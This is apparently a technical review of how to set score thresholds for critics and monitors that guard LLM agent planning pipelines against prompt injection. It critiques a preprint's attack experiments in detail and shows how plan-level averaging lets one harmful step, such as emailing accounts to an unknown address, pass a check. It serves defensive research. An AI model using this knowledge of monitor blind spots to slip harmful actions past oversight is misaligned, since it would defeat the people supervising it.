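With 1,000 harmless plans and 95% confidence, the second term is about 4.3 percentage points, which is too loose for a 1% target. An exact binomial calculation gives a tighter bound. If the threshold is the highest score among 299 harmless plans, the developer can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. This method requires about three times as many plans as the average guarantee.

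There is some evidence that conformal calibration does better than methods without a guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (2026) tested language models that screen emails for phishing, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The other methods missed the target by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and one that used Claude overshot by 3.0 points. Conformal calibration stayed within the target on test emails from the same source as the calibration set.

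When a pipeline scores every step, the developer can apply the rule to whole runs by recording the highest score in each harmless run and taking the quantile of those maxima. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses this method for robot-control models. The method keeps the share of interrupted harmless runs at or below *α* regardless of how the errors in a run are related, so the developer doesn't need the independence formula from the theory.

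None of this limits missed attacks. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) points out that, for a similar rule, the guarantee on needless interventions holds however poor the score is, but a poor score forces a more lenient threshold. In *PrefixGuard*, with a 10% target for false alarms on successful runs, 25 of the 48 trained monitors never raised an alert on any test run. Too many successful runs had reached the monitor's highest risk level, so a threshold that met the target had to lie above every possible score. In the best case, a monitor detected 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. A critic that scores in tenths could have the same problem if it gives many harmless plans its top score.

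### A bound on unsafe runs

A developer who cares more about missed attacks can calibrate on attacked actions instead. Ray gives a rule for runs of up to *H* steps. Let *δ* be the largest acceptable share of unsafe runs, meaning runs in which at least one violating action gets through. The developer sorts the critic's scores for *n* known violations from lowest to highest and calculates

*r* = (*n* + 1)*δ* / *H*, rounded down.

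The threshold is the *r*-th lowest score among the violations in the sample, and the gate blocks any action that scores at or above it. If *r* is 0, the gate blocks everything. The rule limits the chance of missing a violation at any one step to *δ*/*H*, so the chance of at least one miss over *H* steps is at most *δ*. The steps need not be independent, but future violations must be exchangeable with those in the sample.

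Ray tested the rule on simulated 20-step runs, using the score distributions from the earlier worked example, N(0,1) for harmless actions and N(2.5,1) for violations. When the limit on the share of unsafe runs was 0.05, the measured share was 0.0486, and when the limit was 0.20, it was 0.182. These shares are close to the limits because they match the case in which every step is a violation. For the 0.05 limit, a miss rate of 0.0025 per step gives 1 − 0.9975<sup>20</sup> = 0.0488. With fewer violations per run, the share of unsafe runs would be further below the limit.

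A miss rate of 0.0025 per step makes the gate block about 62% of harmless actions, because it puts the threshold at about −0.31, below the average harmless score. Setting the threshold for this miss rate also requires at least 399 known violations, because with fewer *r* is 0.

Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor *H*. The developer takes the lowest score among the violations in each run, since that violation is the most likely to get through, and finds a threshold that few of these scores fall below. This can work with as few as 19 attacked runs at *δ* = 0.05. The sample should contain only attacked runs. If it also contained harmless runs at their natural frequency, and attacks were rarer than 1 in 20, unsafe runs would stay below 5% even with a gate that blocked nothing.

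Real judges did worse than the simulation. When Ray calibrated the 23 judge models on half of the 35 attackers' goals, every gate blocked everything at a 5% target, because *r* is 0 with so few violations. At a 10% target, one of the better judges missed 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless instructions. The rule keeps risk within its target with any judge, but only a good judge keeps false alarms tolerable. On a separate set of 60 actions with a 10% target, a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3% of harmless actions, while a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%.

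As with the quantile rule, this limit holds on average over possible samples. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes an alternative that calculates an upper confidence bound on the error at each threshold and takes the most lenient threshold whose bound meets the target. It recommends this when a single violation would be serious and there is enough data. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* accepts a threshold only if statistical tests support limits on both missed failures and false alarms, and otherwise sets none. Setting none seems the most informative result for a developer, because it shows that the critic is not good enough for the job.

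### Rules that use the run's history

A fixed threshold treats two plans with the same score alike, even if one is a first attempt and the other follows a blocked attack. Ray shows how much this can cost with a small example in which an agent proposes an action and, if the gate blocks it, proposes one more:

| First score | Share of runs | Violations among first proposals | Violations among second proposals |
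|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Low | 60% | 20% | 2% |

Every second proposal gets the same low score. Only the history shows whether it is a probable attack or almost certainly harmless. The risk limit is 0.05, so at most 5% of runs may be unsafe on average, and the cost is the expected number of harmless proposals blocked per run:

| Rule | Best behaviour at the 0.05 limit | Cost |
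|---|---|---|
| Uses the full history | After a high first score, blocks both proposals. After a low one, blocks the first and allows the second in 65% of runs, and allows the first in the rest | 0.551 |
| Uses only the current score and the step number | Blocks everything in 58% of runs. In the rest, blocks high first scores and all second proposals | 0.863 |
| Fixed threshold | Blocks everything in 86% of runs. In the rest, blocks only high scores | 1.137 |

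The fixed threshold blocks about twice as many harmless proposals because it can't block a suspicious second proposal without also blocking every low-scoring first proposal. The number blocked per run can exceed 1 because a run can contain two harmless proposals.

The example assumes that the developer knows every probability, that an allowed action ends the run, and that a block always leads to exactly one more proposal. To meet the limit exactly, each rule may choose at random between two policies at the start of a run. Ray presents the result as a check of the theory, not as an estimate for real agents. To apply it to a pipeline, a developer would have to measure what agents do after a block.

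In the general form of the rule, let *p* be the probability of a violation given the whole history, *w* the cost of blocking a harmless proposal and *λ* the cost of an unsafe run. The gate blocks when

*λp* − *w*(1 − *p*) ≥ Γ,

where Γ is how much more the rest of the run should cost after a block than after a pass. If blocking changes nothing later, Γ is 0 and this is the cost rule from the theory.

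Simpler rules include the history in the score and keep a fixed threshold. *Peak + Accumulation* (2026) scores conversations by their most suspicious turn plus an amount for persistence, and flags a conversation at 0.7. On 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations, the chosen persistence setting of 0.45 detected 90.8% of attacks with 1.20% false alarms, while a setting of 0.6 detected 95.9% with 1.51%. Detection jumped by 12 percentage points near a setting of 0.4, where a conversation with a peak of 0.3 and a suspicious match in every turn first reaches 0.7. Changing this setting therefore has much the same effect as moving the threshold.

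A threshold can also adapt from one run to the next. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal decision theory, which controls average risk over a long period without assuming that the data stay the same. A typical update is

next *t* = *t* + *η*(*ε* − *l*),

where *ε* is the target rate of missed attacks, *η* is the step size, and *l* is 1 if the last run contained a missed attack and 0 otherwise. The threshold creeps up while nothing goes wrong and drops sharply after a miss. This needs someone to find out about each miss, and it tightens the gate only after the harm has happened.

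### Why a threshold may fail on another model or task

The quantile rule's guarantees and the bound on unsafe runs depend on exchangeability, which a new backbone, task or critic prompt can break. In Wang's experiments, where the critic shares the planner's backbone, harmless travel plans had an average deviation score of 0.12 with Qwen-Plus and 0.00 with GPT-4o, while the finance task averaged 0.07 with Qwen-Plus. Each average comes from at most a couple of dozen runs, but a threshold set at a quantile of one group's scores would not have the same false-alarm rate in another.

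The same threshold can also block very different shares of calls on different tasks. Ray placed a 7-billion-parameter judge in front of an agent's tool calls with a threshold of 0.7. It blocked 32% of calls in banking tasks, 35% in tasks on a workplace chat service, 3% in office tasks and none in travel tasks, where no call scored that high. These shares include both attacks and harmless calls. The wording of the critic's prompt also matters. With three versions of the same prompt, one judge's AUC on the same items was 0.65, 0.57 and 0.50. Rewording a prompt can therefore worsen the critic's ranking as well as shift its scores, and a new threshold can correct only the shift.

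Attacks differ between tasks too. A commercial safety classifier that Ray tested flagged 85% of violations in one set and 54% in another, with false-alarm rates of 9% and 10%. Scores on harmless inputs alone would not have revealed the difference in detection. In the earlier examples of robot monitors and of agents with new tools, the false-alarm rate rose instead.

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) set thresholds on validation data and applied them unchanged to several other kinds of data. No type of detector was best on every kind, and those with the best overall ranking were not always the best at low false-alarm rates. A developer who moves to a new task may therefore need a different critic as well as a new threshold. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studied monitors that read a model's internal activity, also fixed the threshold first and then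 tested whether it carried over to other conditions.

A threshold calibrated on a mixture of tasks guarantees only the average false-alarm rate, so most of the false alarms can still fall on one kind of task, as in the earlier example of the outside auditor. Separate thresholds would give each task its own guarantee, but a 1% false-alarm target would require at least 99 harmless plans for every task, and a new set whenever the model or prompt changes.

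### Threshold sweeps

A sweep measures the rates of blocked attacks and false alarms at many thresholds to trace a critic's ROC curve. No published study appears to have done this for a critic's score in a planning pipeline. The closest is the sweep by Shire and Kim described earlier, but it covered classifiers that screen text. Shi and colleagues varied *k* but reported precision, recall and F1, which do not give the false-alarm rate on harmless runs.

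*Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) comes closer to planning, since it tests auditors that check an agent's actions before they run and reports the shares of attack-advancing and other actions they block. However, its auditors only block or pass an action, so each has a single pair of error rates rather than a curve across thresholds. Published figures can also be too favourable if researchers choose the threshold on the test data. *Passing the Test You Trained On* does this for its 1% false-alarm results and acknowledges that doing so favours the detectors, since a developer has to choose the threshold in advance.

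Ray tried three thresholds, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.98, with a 9-billion-parameter judge checking the tool calls of a single running agent. In banking tasks, the judge blocked up to 35% of calls. At that setting, successful attacks fell only from 12 to 9 out of 144, which could easily be chance, and the share of tasks completed fell from 41% to 33%. In workplace chat tasks, the judge blocked at most 3% of calls, and 20 to 28 of 105 attacks succeeded, compared with 25 without the judge. The judge had an AUC of 0.81 on separate instructions, but it was not a useful defence in the running agent at any of the three thresholds.

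## Experiments with fixed attacks on the planning stage

Wang's *PlanFlip*, a preprint from July 2026, appears to be the most direct test so far of fixed score thresholds in a planning pipeline. Wang wrote the attack texts in advance and did not adapt them to the defences. The experiments covered nine language models from 2024 and 2025 and four tasks: a financial report, medical information, help with code, and a travel plan. In each run, one model served as planner, executor and critic. The attack text was in the material that the planner read before writing the plan, and was designed to replace the goal, reorder the priorities, supply false facts or change the planner's role. There were 3,479 runs, including harmless ones for comparison. The tools were simulated, so no attack could cause real damage.

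Most models had 14 runs for each combination of task and attack, or 56 runs per attack across the four tasks. The outcome often depended only on the combination. With Grok-3, the critic reported a problem in either all 14 runs or none of them for 13 of the 16 combinations. Wang's confidence intervals treat the runs as independent, so they are probably too narrow for applying the results to a fifth task.

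### Two checks with a threshold of 0.4

Besides the critic, Wang tested two checks that need only the goal and the plan, so they can run before the executor starts. GoalAnchorCheck asks the pipeline's own model to rate how well each step fits the user's goal, from 0 to 1, where high is good. For a plan with *n* steps and ratings *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>n</sub>, it flags the plan if

(*a*<sub>1</sub> + … + *a*<sub>n</sub>) / *n* < 0.4.

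Wang's main text describes this check as keyword matching, but the appendix, which is more detailed, describes ratings by a model.

CrossAgentConsensus uses the reference plan described earlier, which a planner from another model family writes without seeing the attack text. It flags the pipeline's plan if the edit distance between the two plans, divided by the length of the longer plan, exceeds 0.4, so two five-step plans would have to differ in at least three steps to trigger a flag.

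The attack text can't influence the reference plan, but two models rarely write the same plan for the same goal, so the distance includes ordinary differences between models as well as the effect of the attack. *PlanGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection in tool-using agents, deals with a similar problem. Its isolated planner receives only the user's instruction and the tool definitions, and lists the actions the task requires. Exact matching against this list would cause false alarms, because an agent can carry out the same action in a slightly different form. *PlanGuard* therefore uses a model to judge whether an unmatched action still fits what the user wanted. It also checks each action separately, so one unexpected action can raise a flag no matter how many others match.

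### How an average hides one bad step

GoalAnchorCheck averages step scores over the whole plan, which can hide a single harmful step. Suppose the finance plan has four steps that each score 0.9 for fit with the goal, and a fifth that sends the accounts to an unknown address and scores 0. The average is (4 × 0.9 + 0) / 5 = 0.72, above the threshold of 0.4, so the plan passes.

| Steps scoring 0, out of five | Average score | Flagged at 0.4? |
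|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | No |
| 1 | 0.72 | No |
| 2 | 0.54 | No |
| 3 | 0.36 | Yes |

The attacker has to corrupt most of this plan before the check flags it. In a longer plan, a single bad step lowers the average less. If one of *n* steps scores 0 and the others score 0.9, the average is 0.9(*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 0.81 for ten steps. Even in a two-step plan, the average is 0.45, which is above the threshold. A developer could raise the threshold to 0.75 to catch one bad step in a five-step plan, but this would miss one in a ten-step plan and would also flag any harmless plan whose steps averaged 0.7.

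CrossAgentConsensus has the same weakness. If the reference plan matches the original five steps, the pipeline's plan can contain three extra steps and still pass, since 3/8 is 0.375.

Wang's results don't show how much this matters in practice, because the attacks changed so much of each plan. The average edit distance between an attacked plan and a harmless plan by the same model was between 0.45 and 0.77 for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, depending on the attack. An attack that added one step to an otherwise normal plan would be a harder test for both checks.

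The check could use the lowest step score instead of the average. In the finance example that score is 0, so the check would flag the plan at any threshold above 0. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method for scoring agents step by step, uses a weighted average by default but recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying.

The minimum score causes more false alarms as plans get longer, like any check repeated at every step. A step such as "check the formatting" might score low only because it has little to do with quarterly finances.

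*Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a compromise in AgentPex, a tool that grades records of agents' runs on several criteria. Some criteria are critical, and the final score is

min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores).

A good average can't make up for a critical failure, but a poor score on a minor criterion only lowers the average. A developer could apply the same formula to a plan by marking the steps that can't be undone as critical. If the formatting step scored 0.3 and the other four scored 0.9, the plan would score 0.78 and pass. If the email step, which can't be undone, scored 0, the plan would score 0.

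The best way to combine step scores depends on what goes wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compared four rules on 13 datasets of runs. Its scores are higher for worse steps, so its maximum corresponds to the minimum above. The maximum was best or tied for best on only three datasets, and the average of the three highest scores beat it significantly on three. Averaging a few high scores helped in arithmetic, where a wrong answer slightly disturbed several steps. The maximum worked well on agent tasks, where a single step in which the agent gave up dominated the run.

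An attack that adds one harmful step resembles the failures in the agent tasks more than those in the arithmetic, although these datasets contained no attacks. Averaging the three worst steps would not help in the finance example, because their average alignment would be (0 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.6 and the plan would still pass.

### How many attacked plans the checks flagged

The table below gives detection rates for three of Wang's nine models. Each cell shows the average over the four attack types, with the lowest and highest in brackets. "Either" means at least one of the two checks flagged the plan.

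| Pipeline's model | GoalAnchorCheck | CrossAgentConsensus | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% (84–95%) | 93% (89–97%) | 99% (96–100%) |
| GPT-4o | 43% (12–75%) | 71% (43–89%) | 79% (71–91%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13% (2–23%) | 94% (80–100%) | 94% (80–100%) |

GoalAnchorCheck worked well with GPT-5 but poorly with Llama-3.3-70B at the same threshold. It uses the pipeline's own model for its ratings, so the check is lenient when that model rates too generously or overlooks details. With Llama-3.3-70B, CrossAgentConsensus alone flagged as many plans as the two checks together.

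CrossAgentConsensus had high detection rates with all three models, but these rates mean little without the false-alarm rate on harmless plans, because a check that flagged every plan would detect every attack. The rates also include plans that the attack may not have changed in any important way, since Wang counted every run with an attack text as an attacked run.

The text of the preprint often disagrees with its tables:

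| Result | Text | Tables |
|---|---|---|
| GoalAnchorCheck on GPT-4o | 0–25% | 12–75% |
| CrossAgentConsensus on GPT-4o | 71–89% | 43–89% |
| CrossAgentConsensus on Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 80–100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B's critique of its own plans | 0% | 30–100% |
| Model and attack pairs with at least 90% detection by either check | 28 of 36 | 25 of 36 |
| Pairs in which the two checks together beat every simpler defence | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

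All six differences favour either the new checks or the argument for a second backbone. The tables are probably more reliable than the text because they give results for each model and attack, but nobody can confirm this without the underlying data. Wang has promised to release it if a journal or conference accepts the paper.

The simpler defences in the last row were a filter for known attack phrases, a safety check by the pipeline's own model, and self-critique, in which that model critiques its own plan. The phrase filter detected nothing because the attack texts contained none of its phrases. With Qwen-Plus, self-critique detected every attacked plan for three of the four attack types, so it did at least as well as the two new checks on those three. Four of the eleven wins for the new checks involve DeepSeek-R1. The attacks did not change that model's plans, so CrossAgentConsensus must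 have flagged them for some other reason.

### What "attack success" measures

Wang reports that GPT-5 had the highest attack success rate of the nine models, at 68%, and concludes that more capable models are more vulnerable. But Wang counts an attack as successful when the pipeline's own critic flags the result, so the rate rises when the critic detects more attacks. Wang also reports "stealth", the share of attacked runs that the critic rates as aligned, but this is always 100% minus the success rate and so isn't a separate measurement.

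| Pipeline's model | Critic reports a problem ("attack success") | Critic reports alignment ("stealth") | Average change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68% | 32% | 0.55 |
| Qwen-Plus | 57% | 43% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 100% | 0.73 |

By the usual definitions, the first column of figures is the critic's detection rate, so GPT-5 may have been the most vulnerable planner, the most observant critic, or both. The last column, the edit distance from a harmless plan by the same model, doesn't depend on the critic. It shows no sign that attacks affected GPT-5's plans more than the other models' plans. GPT-5's plans also varied more between harmless runs, so part of its 0.55 edit distance isn't due to the attacks.

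The same problem affects Wang's conclusion that vague tasks are more vulnerable than concrete ones. Wang bases this on attack success rates for Qwen-Plus of 81% on the financial report and 44% on the travel plan. If these are detection rates, the critic caught more attacks on the vague task. The detailed results for Qwen-Plus also average to different figures, about 70% and 49%, with the medical task lowest at 41%. The pattern reverses for GPT-5, where the travel plan has by far the highest rate, at 96%, but GPT-5's critic also objected to about half of the harmless travel plans.

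Wang also removed the critic and reports an attack success rate of 100% for every model. Without a critic, there is no verdict to count. Wang reports a deviation score of 0 and a stealth rate of 0% in the same results, so these numbers are probably defaults that the software recorded when it found no verdict. Elsewhere, Wang reports a success rate of 15% for DeepSeek-R1 under two of the attacks without the critic, which contradicts the 100% reported for all nine models.

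With Qwen-Plus, the critic objected in 69% of the attacked runs. Wang compares this with the 100% reported without a critic, and takes the fall as evidence that the critic filters out attacks. A consistent comparison would count the attacked runs to which no critic objects, which fall from 100% to 31% with Qwen-Plus and from 100% to 96% with GPT-4o. Even this doesn't show that the critic blocked any attacks, because it gives its verdict after the executor has finished.

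Switching on the two checks lowered the reported attack success rate for Qwen-Plus from 69% to 62%, a difference of two runs out of the 32 in each condition. In the main experiment, the two checks together flagged 78% to 100% of Qwen-Plus's attacked plans, depending on the attack. If each flag had stopped the run, far fewer attacked plans would have reached the critic.

### Whether a shared backbone blinds the critic

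With GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, the critic rated almost every attacked plan as aligned, although the plans had changed considerably. Wang calls this the correlated-agent blind spot, attributes it to the agents sharing a backbone, and concludes that a pipeline needs models from different families to be secure.

Wang had two judge models score 200 runs from these pipelines to check whether the plans had departed from the goal. The judges rated how well each plan fitted the goal, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), without seeing the critic's verdict. Harmless plans averaged 1.00. Attacked plans that the critic had called aligned averaged 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.68 for Llama-3.3-70B, so the critics had missed some real deviations.

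A developer can't work out from these averages how many attacks a threshold on the judges' scores would catch. An average of 0.80 could mean that one plan in five scored 0 and the rest scored 1, in which case a threshold of 0.4 would flag 20% of the plans. If every plan scored 0.80, the same threshold would flag none.

The judges were DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B. Wang says that neither shared a backbone with the attacked pipelines, but Llama-3.3-70B was the backbone of one of them. The reported averages come from DeepSeek-V3.1, so they don't depend on a model judging itself. According to Wang, both judges gave attacked plans substantially lower scores, and their ratings of those plans correlated at about 0.92 to 0.94. The second judge matters more for the explanation, because Llama-3.3-70B apparently detected deviations as a judge that it had missed as a critic.

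Its self-critique results support this too. When Wang asked Llama-3.3-70B to critique its own plans, it flagged 30% to 100% of the attacked ones, depending on the attack. The model could clearly recognise many of these deviations, so the critic's instructions or the material it read must have been part of the problem. The critic also reads the output of every step, which may distract it from the plan. Wang's explanation fits GPT-4o better, since its self-critique flagged at most 10% of attacked plans for any attack type.

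All nine pipelines had a shared backbone, but only two showed this pattern, so a shared backbone can't be sufficient for a blind spot. GPT-5's critic objected to 68% of the attacked runs of a GPT-5 planner. In Wang's formal description, the critic receives the goal, the plan and the outputs but not the attack text, so the attack can reach the critic only through what the planner and executor write.

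A simpler explanation for GPT-4o's missed attacks is that it is a lenient critic of any plan. Wang tested each critic only on plans by the same model, so swapping critics would help separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o missed attacks in its own plans but caught them in GPT-5's, the shared backbone would be the likely cause. If it missed them in both, the cause would be its general leniency.

The success of CrossAgentConsensus doesn't settle the question either, because its reference planner both runs on a different model from the pipeline's planner and never receives the attack text. For both GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, attacked plans had an average edit distance above 0.4 from the same model's harmless plans under every attack. A reference plan from the same model, written without the attack text, might therefore have exposed many of the attacks. *PlanGuard* relies on isolating the planner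 in this way.

*VeriHarness* (2026), a study of agents that check long tasks, explains how a model can usefully verify its own work. A verifier can focus on one claim, look up a source or repeat a calculation, even if the model that wrote the work had the same tools. In the finance pipeline, a critic that uses the same underlying model as the planner could check every recipient against the user's request without judging the whole plan at once.

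There is better evidence that different models miss different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested newer models as judges of agents' work. On average, the wrong verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. When one judge in a pair was wrong, the other would therefore often be right. But the judges err by being too strict as well as too lenient, so a rule that flags whatever either judge rejects would also include false alarms from both.

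Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared reviewers more directly, though without an attacker. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and a fresh session of Claude then reviewed them. With the same instructions, GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 32.1% and Claude 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. The lightest reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 27.0%, slightly below Claude, so using a different model did not always improve the score.

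The two stronger reviewers found partly different errors. In one round, Claude found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 in common:

| Two reviews by | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Claude and Claude | 64 of 150 (43%) |
| Claude and GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (57%) |

The mixed pair clearly did better than two reviews by Claude. It did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, which found 76 of 145 errors compared with the mixed pair's 82, so part of the gain may come from using a better reviewer. Both reviewers missed the same 65 of the 150 errors (43%), far more than they would have if their misses were unrelated to how hard each error was to find.

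If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54.

A different model also raises false alarms of its own. Song estimates that gaps in the reviewer's knowledge caused about 9% of the false alarms from the other vendors' models. Most of these were claims that a tool or feature did not exist. An older critic could make the same mistake about a new tool in a finance plan.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends directly measuring how much the judge's errors overlap with the worker's, because a judge on a different model helps only if its errors differ. For a planning pipeline, this means collecting attacked plans from the planner in use and counting how many each candidate critic accepts. Choosing a critic because it comes from another vendor is a poor substitute for this test. In a later study by Wang, an audit by another vendor's model was the weakest of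 four defences.

### Attacks on newer models

No independent group appears to have repeated *PlanFlip*. The closest thing to a replication is the later study *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, which applies the same four types of attack to GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, Grok-4, Grok-4.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The attack goes directly into the plan, which requires more access than planting a document.

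The study also measures attack success better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether the final plan achieves the attacker's goal, so an attack no longer counts as successful just because the critic objects to it. The judges are not fully independent, since both models also served as agents in the experiment. They agreed only moderately well, with a kappa of 0.61 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

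When the system only logged its flags, attacks that replaced the goal succeeded in 4.2% of runs, and attacks that changed the agent's role succeeded in 66.1%. In *PlanFlip*, replacing the goal had the highest reported success rate with GPT-5, at 90%. This reversal would make sense if the 4.2% figure measured how easily the critic noticed an attack, because a plan with a different goal is easy to recognise. But the models, tasks and attacker's access also changed, so the change in measure may not fully explain the reversal.

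Other groups have used different methods to confirm that attackers can influence planners. In *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026), the attacker writes misleading descriptions of the worker agents a planner chooses from. One attack, meant to keep a web-browsing agent out of the plan, reduced that agent's participation to zero or nearly zero with all six planner models. Across the attacks, changing the planner's model altered the size of the effect but not its direction.

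*FlowSteer* (Li, Wu and Kan, 2026) shows that prompts can steer how a system organises its agents and how malicious content spreads between them. Its defence, FlowGuard, works on the input rather than scoring the finished plan. These studies make it likely that newer planners are still open to attack, but they don't provide new detection rates for GoalAnchorCheck or CrossAgentConsensus at a threshold of 0.4.

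## Harmless runs: false alarms and completed tasks

Detection rates like those in the previous section are useful only alongside results from harmless runs. These results can include the false-alarm rate, the completion rate for benign tasks, and the extra time or money the defence requires.

A good result on one of these measures doesn't imply good results on the others. A defence that never raises a flag can still make a task fail, for example by deleting information the planner needs. A defence with many false alarms can leave completion almost unchanged if the flagged tasks succeed on retry, but each retry adds time and cost. A defence can even shorten runs by causing the pipeline to abandon difficult tasks. Task accuracy under attack, which Shi and colleagues reported for SAIGuard, measures none of the three.

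### Harmless plans that Wang's critic flagged

Wang ran all nine models on the four tasks without any attack text, as a baseline for the attacked runs. In 29 of the 36 combinations of model and task, the critic approved every harmless plan. The table shows the other seven, with the share of attacked plans that the same critic flagged on the same task.

| Model and task | Harmless | Goal replaced | Priorities reordered | False facts | Role changed |
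|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, travel | 52% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 100% |
| Grok-3, code | 29% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, travel | 29% | 21% | 93% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, finance | 17% | 98% | 69% | 15% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, code | 7% | 100% | 0% | 29% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, code | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5, code | 2% | 100% | 12% | 29% | 100% |

In 11 of these 28 comparisons, the critic flagged a smaller share of attacked plans than of harmless ones. Several of these gaps reflect a single run, but Grok-3's critic flagged four of 14 harmless coding plans and none of the 28 with false facts or reordered priorities, so it raised only false alarms in those comparisons.

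Twenty-nine combinations had no false alarms, but not all of them detected attacks. Llama-3.3-70B's critic never flagged any plan, harmless or attacked.

Wang gives the critic's false-alarm rate as 2% to 18%, although three of the seven figures in the table are higher. The range probably refers to each model's average over the four tasks. The nonzero averages run from 2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o to 18% for GPT-5. These averages don't show how much the rate varied by task. GPT-5's critic approved every harmless medical plan but objected to half of the harmless travel plans.

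Each task was a single harmless request, which Wang ran 41 to 52 times with GPT-5 and 14 times each with Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick. Four flags in 14 runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 55%. Like the intervals for the attacked runs, this one applies only to the request tested, so a single travel request can't give a false-alarm rate for travel planning in general.

The flags in this experiment did not prevent any task from being completed, because the critic raised them only after the executor had finished. Wang measured neither completion nor added cost on the harmless runs. If each flag had permanently stopped the run, and the pipeline had completed 90% of the plans that passed, GPT-5's completion rate on the travel task would have been about 43% under the formula for benign task completion.

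### One threshold for four tasks

The percentages above describe the critic's verdicts. The critic also gave each plan a deviation score, where high is bad, and a developer could apply a threshold to that score instead. GPT-5's average scores suggest that one threshold would not suit all four tasks:

| Task | Mean score, harmless plans | Mean scores, four kinds of attacked plan |
|---|---|---|
| Finance report | 0.20 | 0.24 to 0.67 |
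| Medical information | 0.13 | 0.26 to 0.58 |
| Help with code | 0.16 | 0.22 to 0.81 |
| Travel plan | 0.40 | 0.62 to 0.70 |

Within each task, every group of attacked plans scored higher on average than the harmless plans, but this does not always hold across tasks. Harmless travel plans averaged 0.40, while finance plans written after the planner had read false facts averaged 0.24. Of the 16 groups of attacked plans, five had a lower mean than the harmless travel plans and one had the same mean.

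These means, like the judges' averages in the previous section, don't show how many plans a given threshold would flag, and Wang does not give the distributions. The critic's verdicts on harmless travel plans were divided, which suggests a mixture of high and low scores.

The means still set some limits. For scores between 0 and 1 with mean *m*, the share at or above a threshold *t* is

at most *m* / *t*

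at least (*m* − *t*) / (1 − *t*), if *t* is below *m*.

If a developer wants to flag 90% of the finance plans with false facts, the first limit caps the threshold at 0.24 / 0.9, or about 0.27. By the second limit, that threshold flags at least (0.40 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27), or about 18%, of the harmless travel plans. The real figure would almost certainly be higher, because this calculation assumes the score distributions most favourable to the defence, with nine in ten attacked plans scoring exactly at the threshold and the rest scoring 0.

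Some of the low scores on attacked plans may be correct, because the attack may not have affected those plans. The finance plans with false facts had an average edit distance of 0.44 from a harmless plan, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5's harmless finance plans themselves, so the attack may have failed in a good share of those runs. Excluding the failed attacks would raise the mean score for attacked plans and weaken the case against a single threshold, but nobody can do so without the individual plans.

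A separate threshold for each type of task would avoid the conflict between finance and travel, but the pipeline would have to classify each request first. An attacker who could make a finance request look like a travel request would then face the more lenient threshold.

### The two added checks

Wang reports detection rates for GoalAnchorCheck and CrossAgentConsensus but no false-alarm rate for either. Wang could measure both false-alarm rates by running the checks on the harmless plans that already exist.

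The harmless runs provide indirect evidence about how often CrossAgentConsensus raises false alarms. This check flags a plan whose edit distance from another model's plan exceeds 0.4, and harmless plans by the same model often differ from each other by more than that. The mean distance was 0.54 for o1's finance plans, 0.48 for its travel plans, 0.45 for GPT-5's coding plans and 0.41 for its travel plans. By the second limit above, at least 23% of o1's harmless finance plans would exceed the threshold even if the reference plan also came from o1. A reference plan from a different model family probably increases the distance.

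The o1 results also show that the distance can reveal little about an attack. When the attack reordered the priorities in the finance task, o1's plans had an average distance of 0.47, less than the 0.54 for harmless plans. Yet o1's critic flagged all of those attacked plans, which had visible problems that a count of changed steps did not capture.

GoalAnchorCheck is harder to assess because its ratings come from the pipeline's own model. A model that rates as strictly as GPT-5 might also give low ratings to the steps of a harmless travel plan. If GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B rated their own harmless plans as highly as the outside judge did, at an average of 1.00, the check would raise no false alarms on those two models.

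CrossAgentConsensus flagged all of DeepSeek-R1's attacked plans, about 56 for each type of attack. But the recorded edit distance between those plans and R1's harmless plans is 0.00, so the attacks apparently changed nothing. The reference planner does not receive the attack text. If both plans in the comparison are the same with and without an attack, the check cannot distinguish the two cases and may flag R1's harmless plans just as often. This is an inference from the published figures, since Wang does not report running the check on harmless plans.

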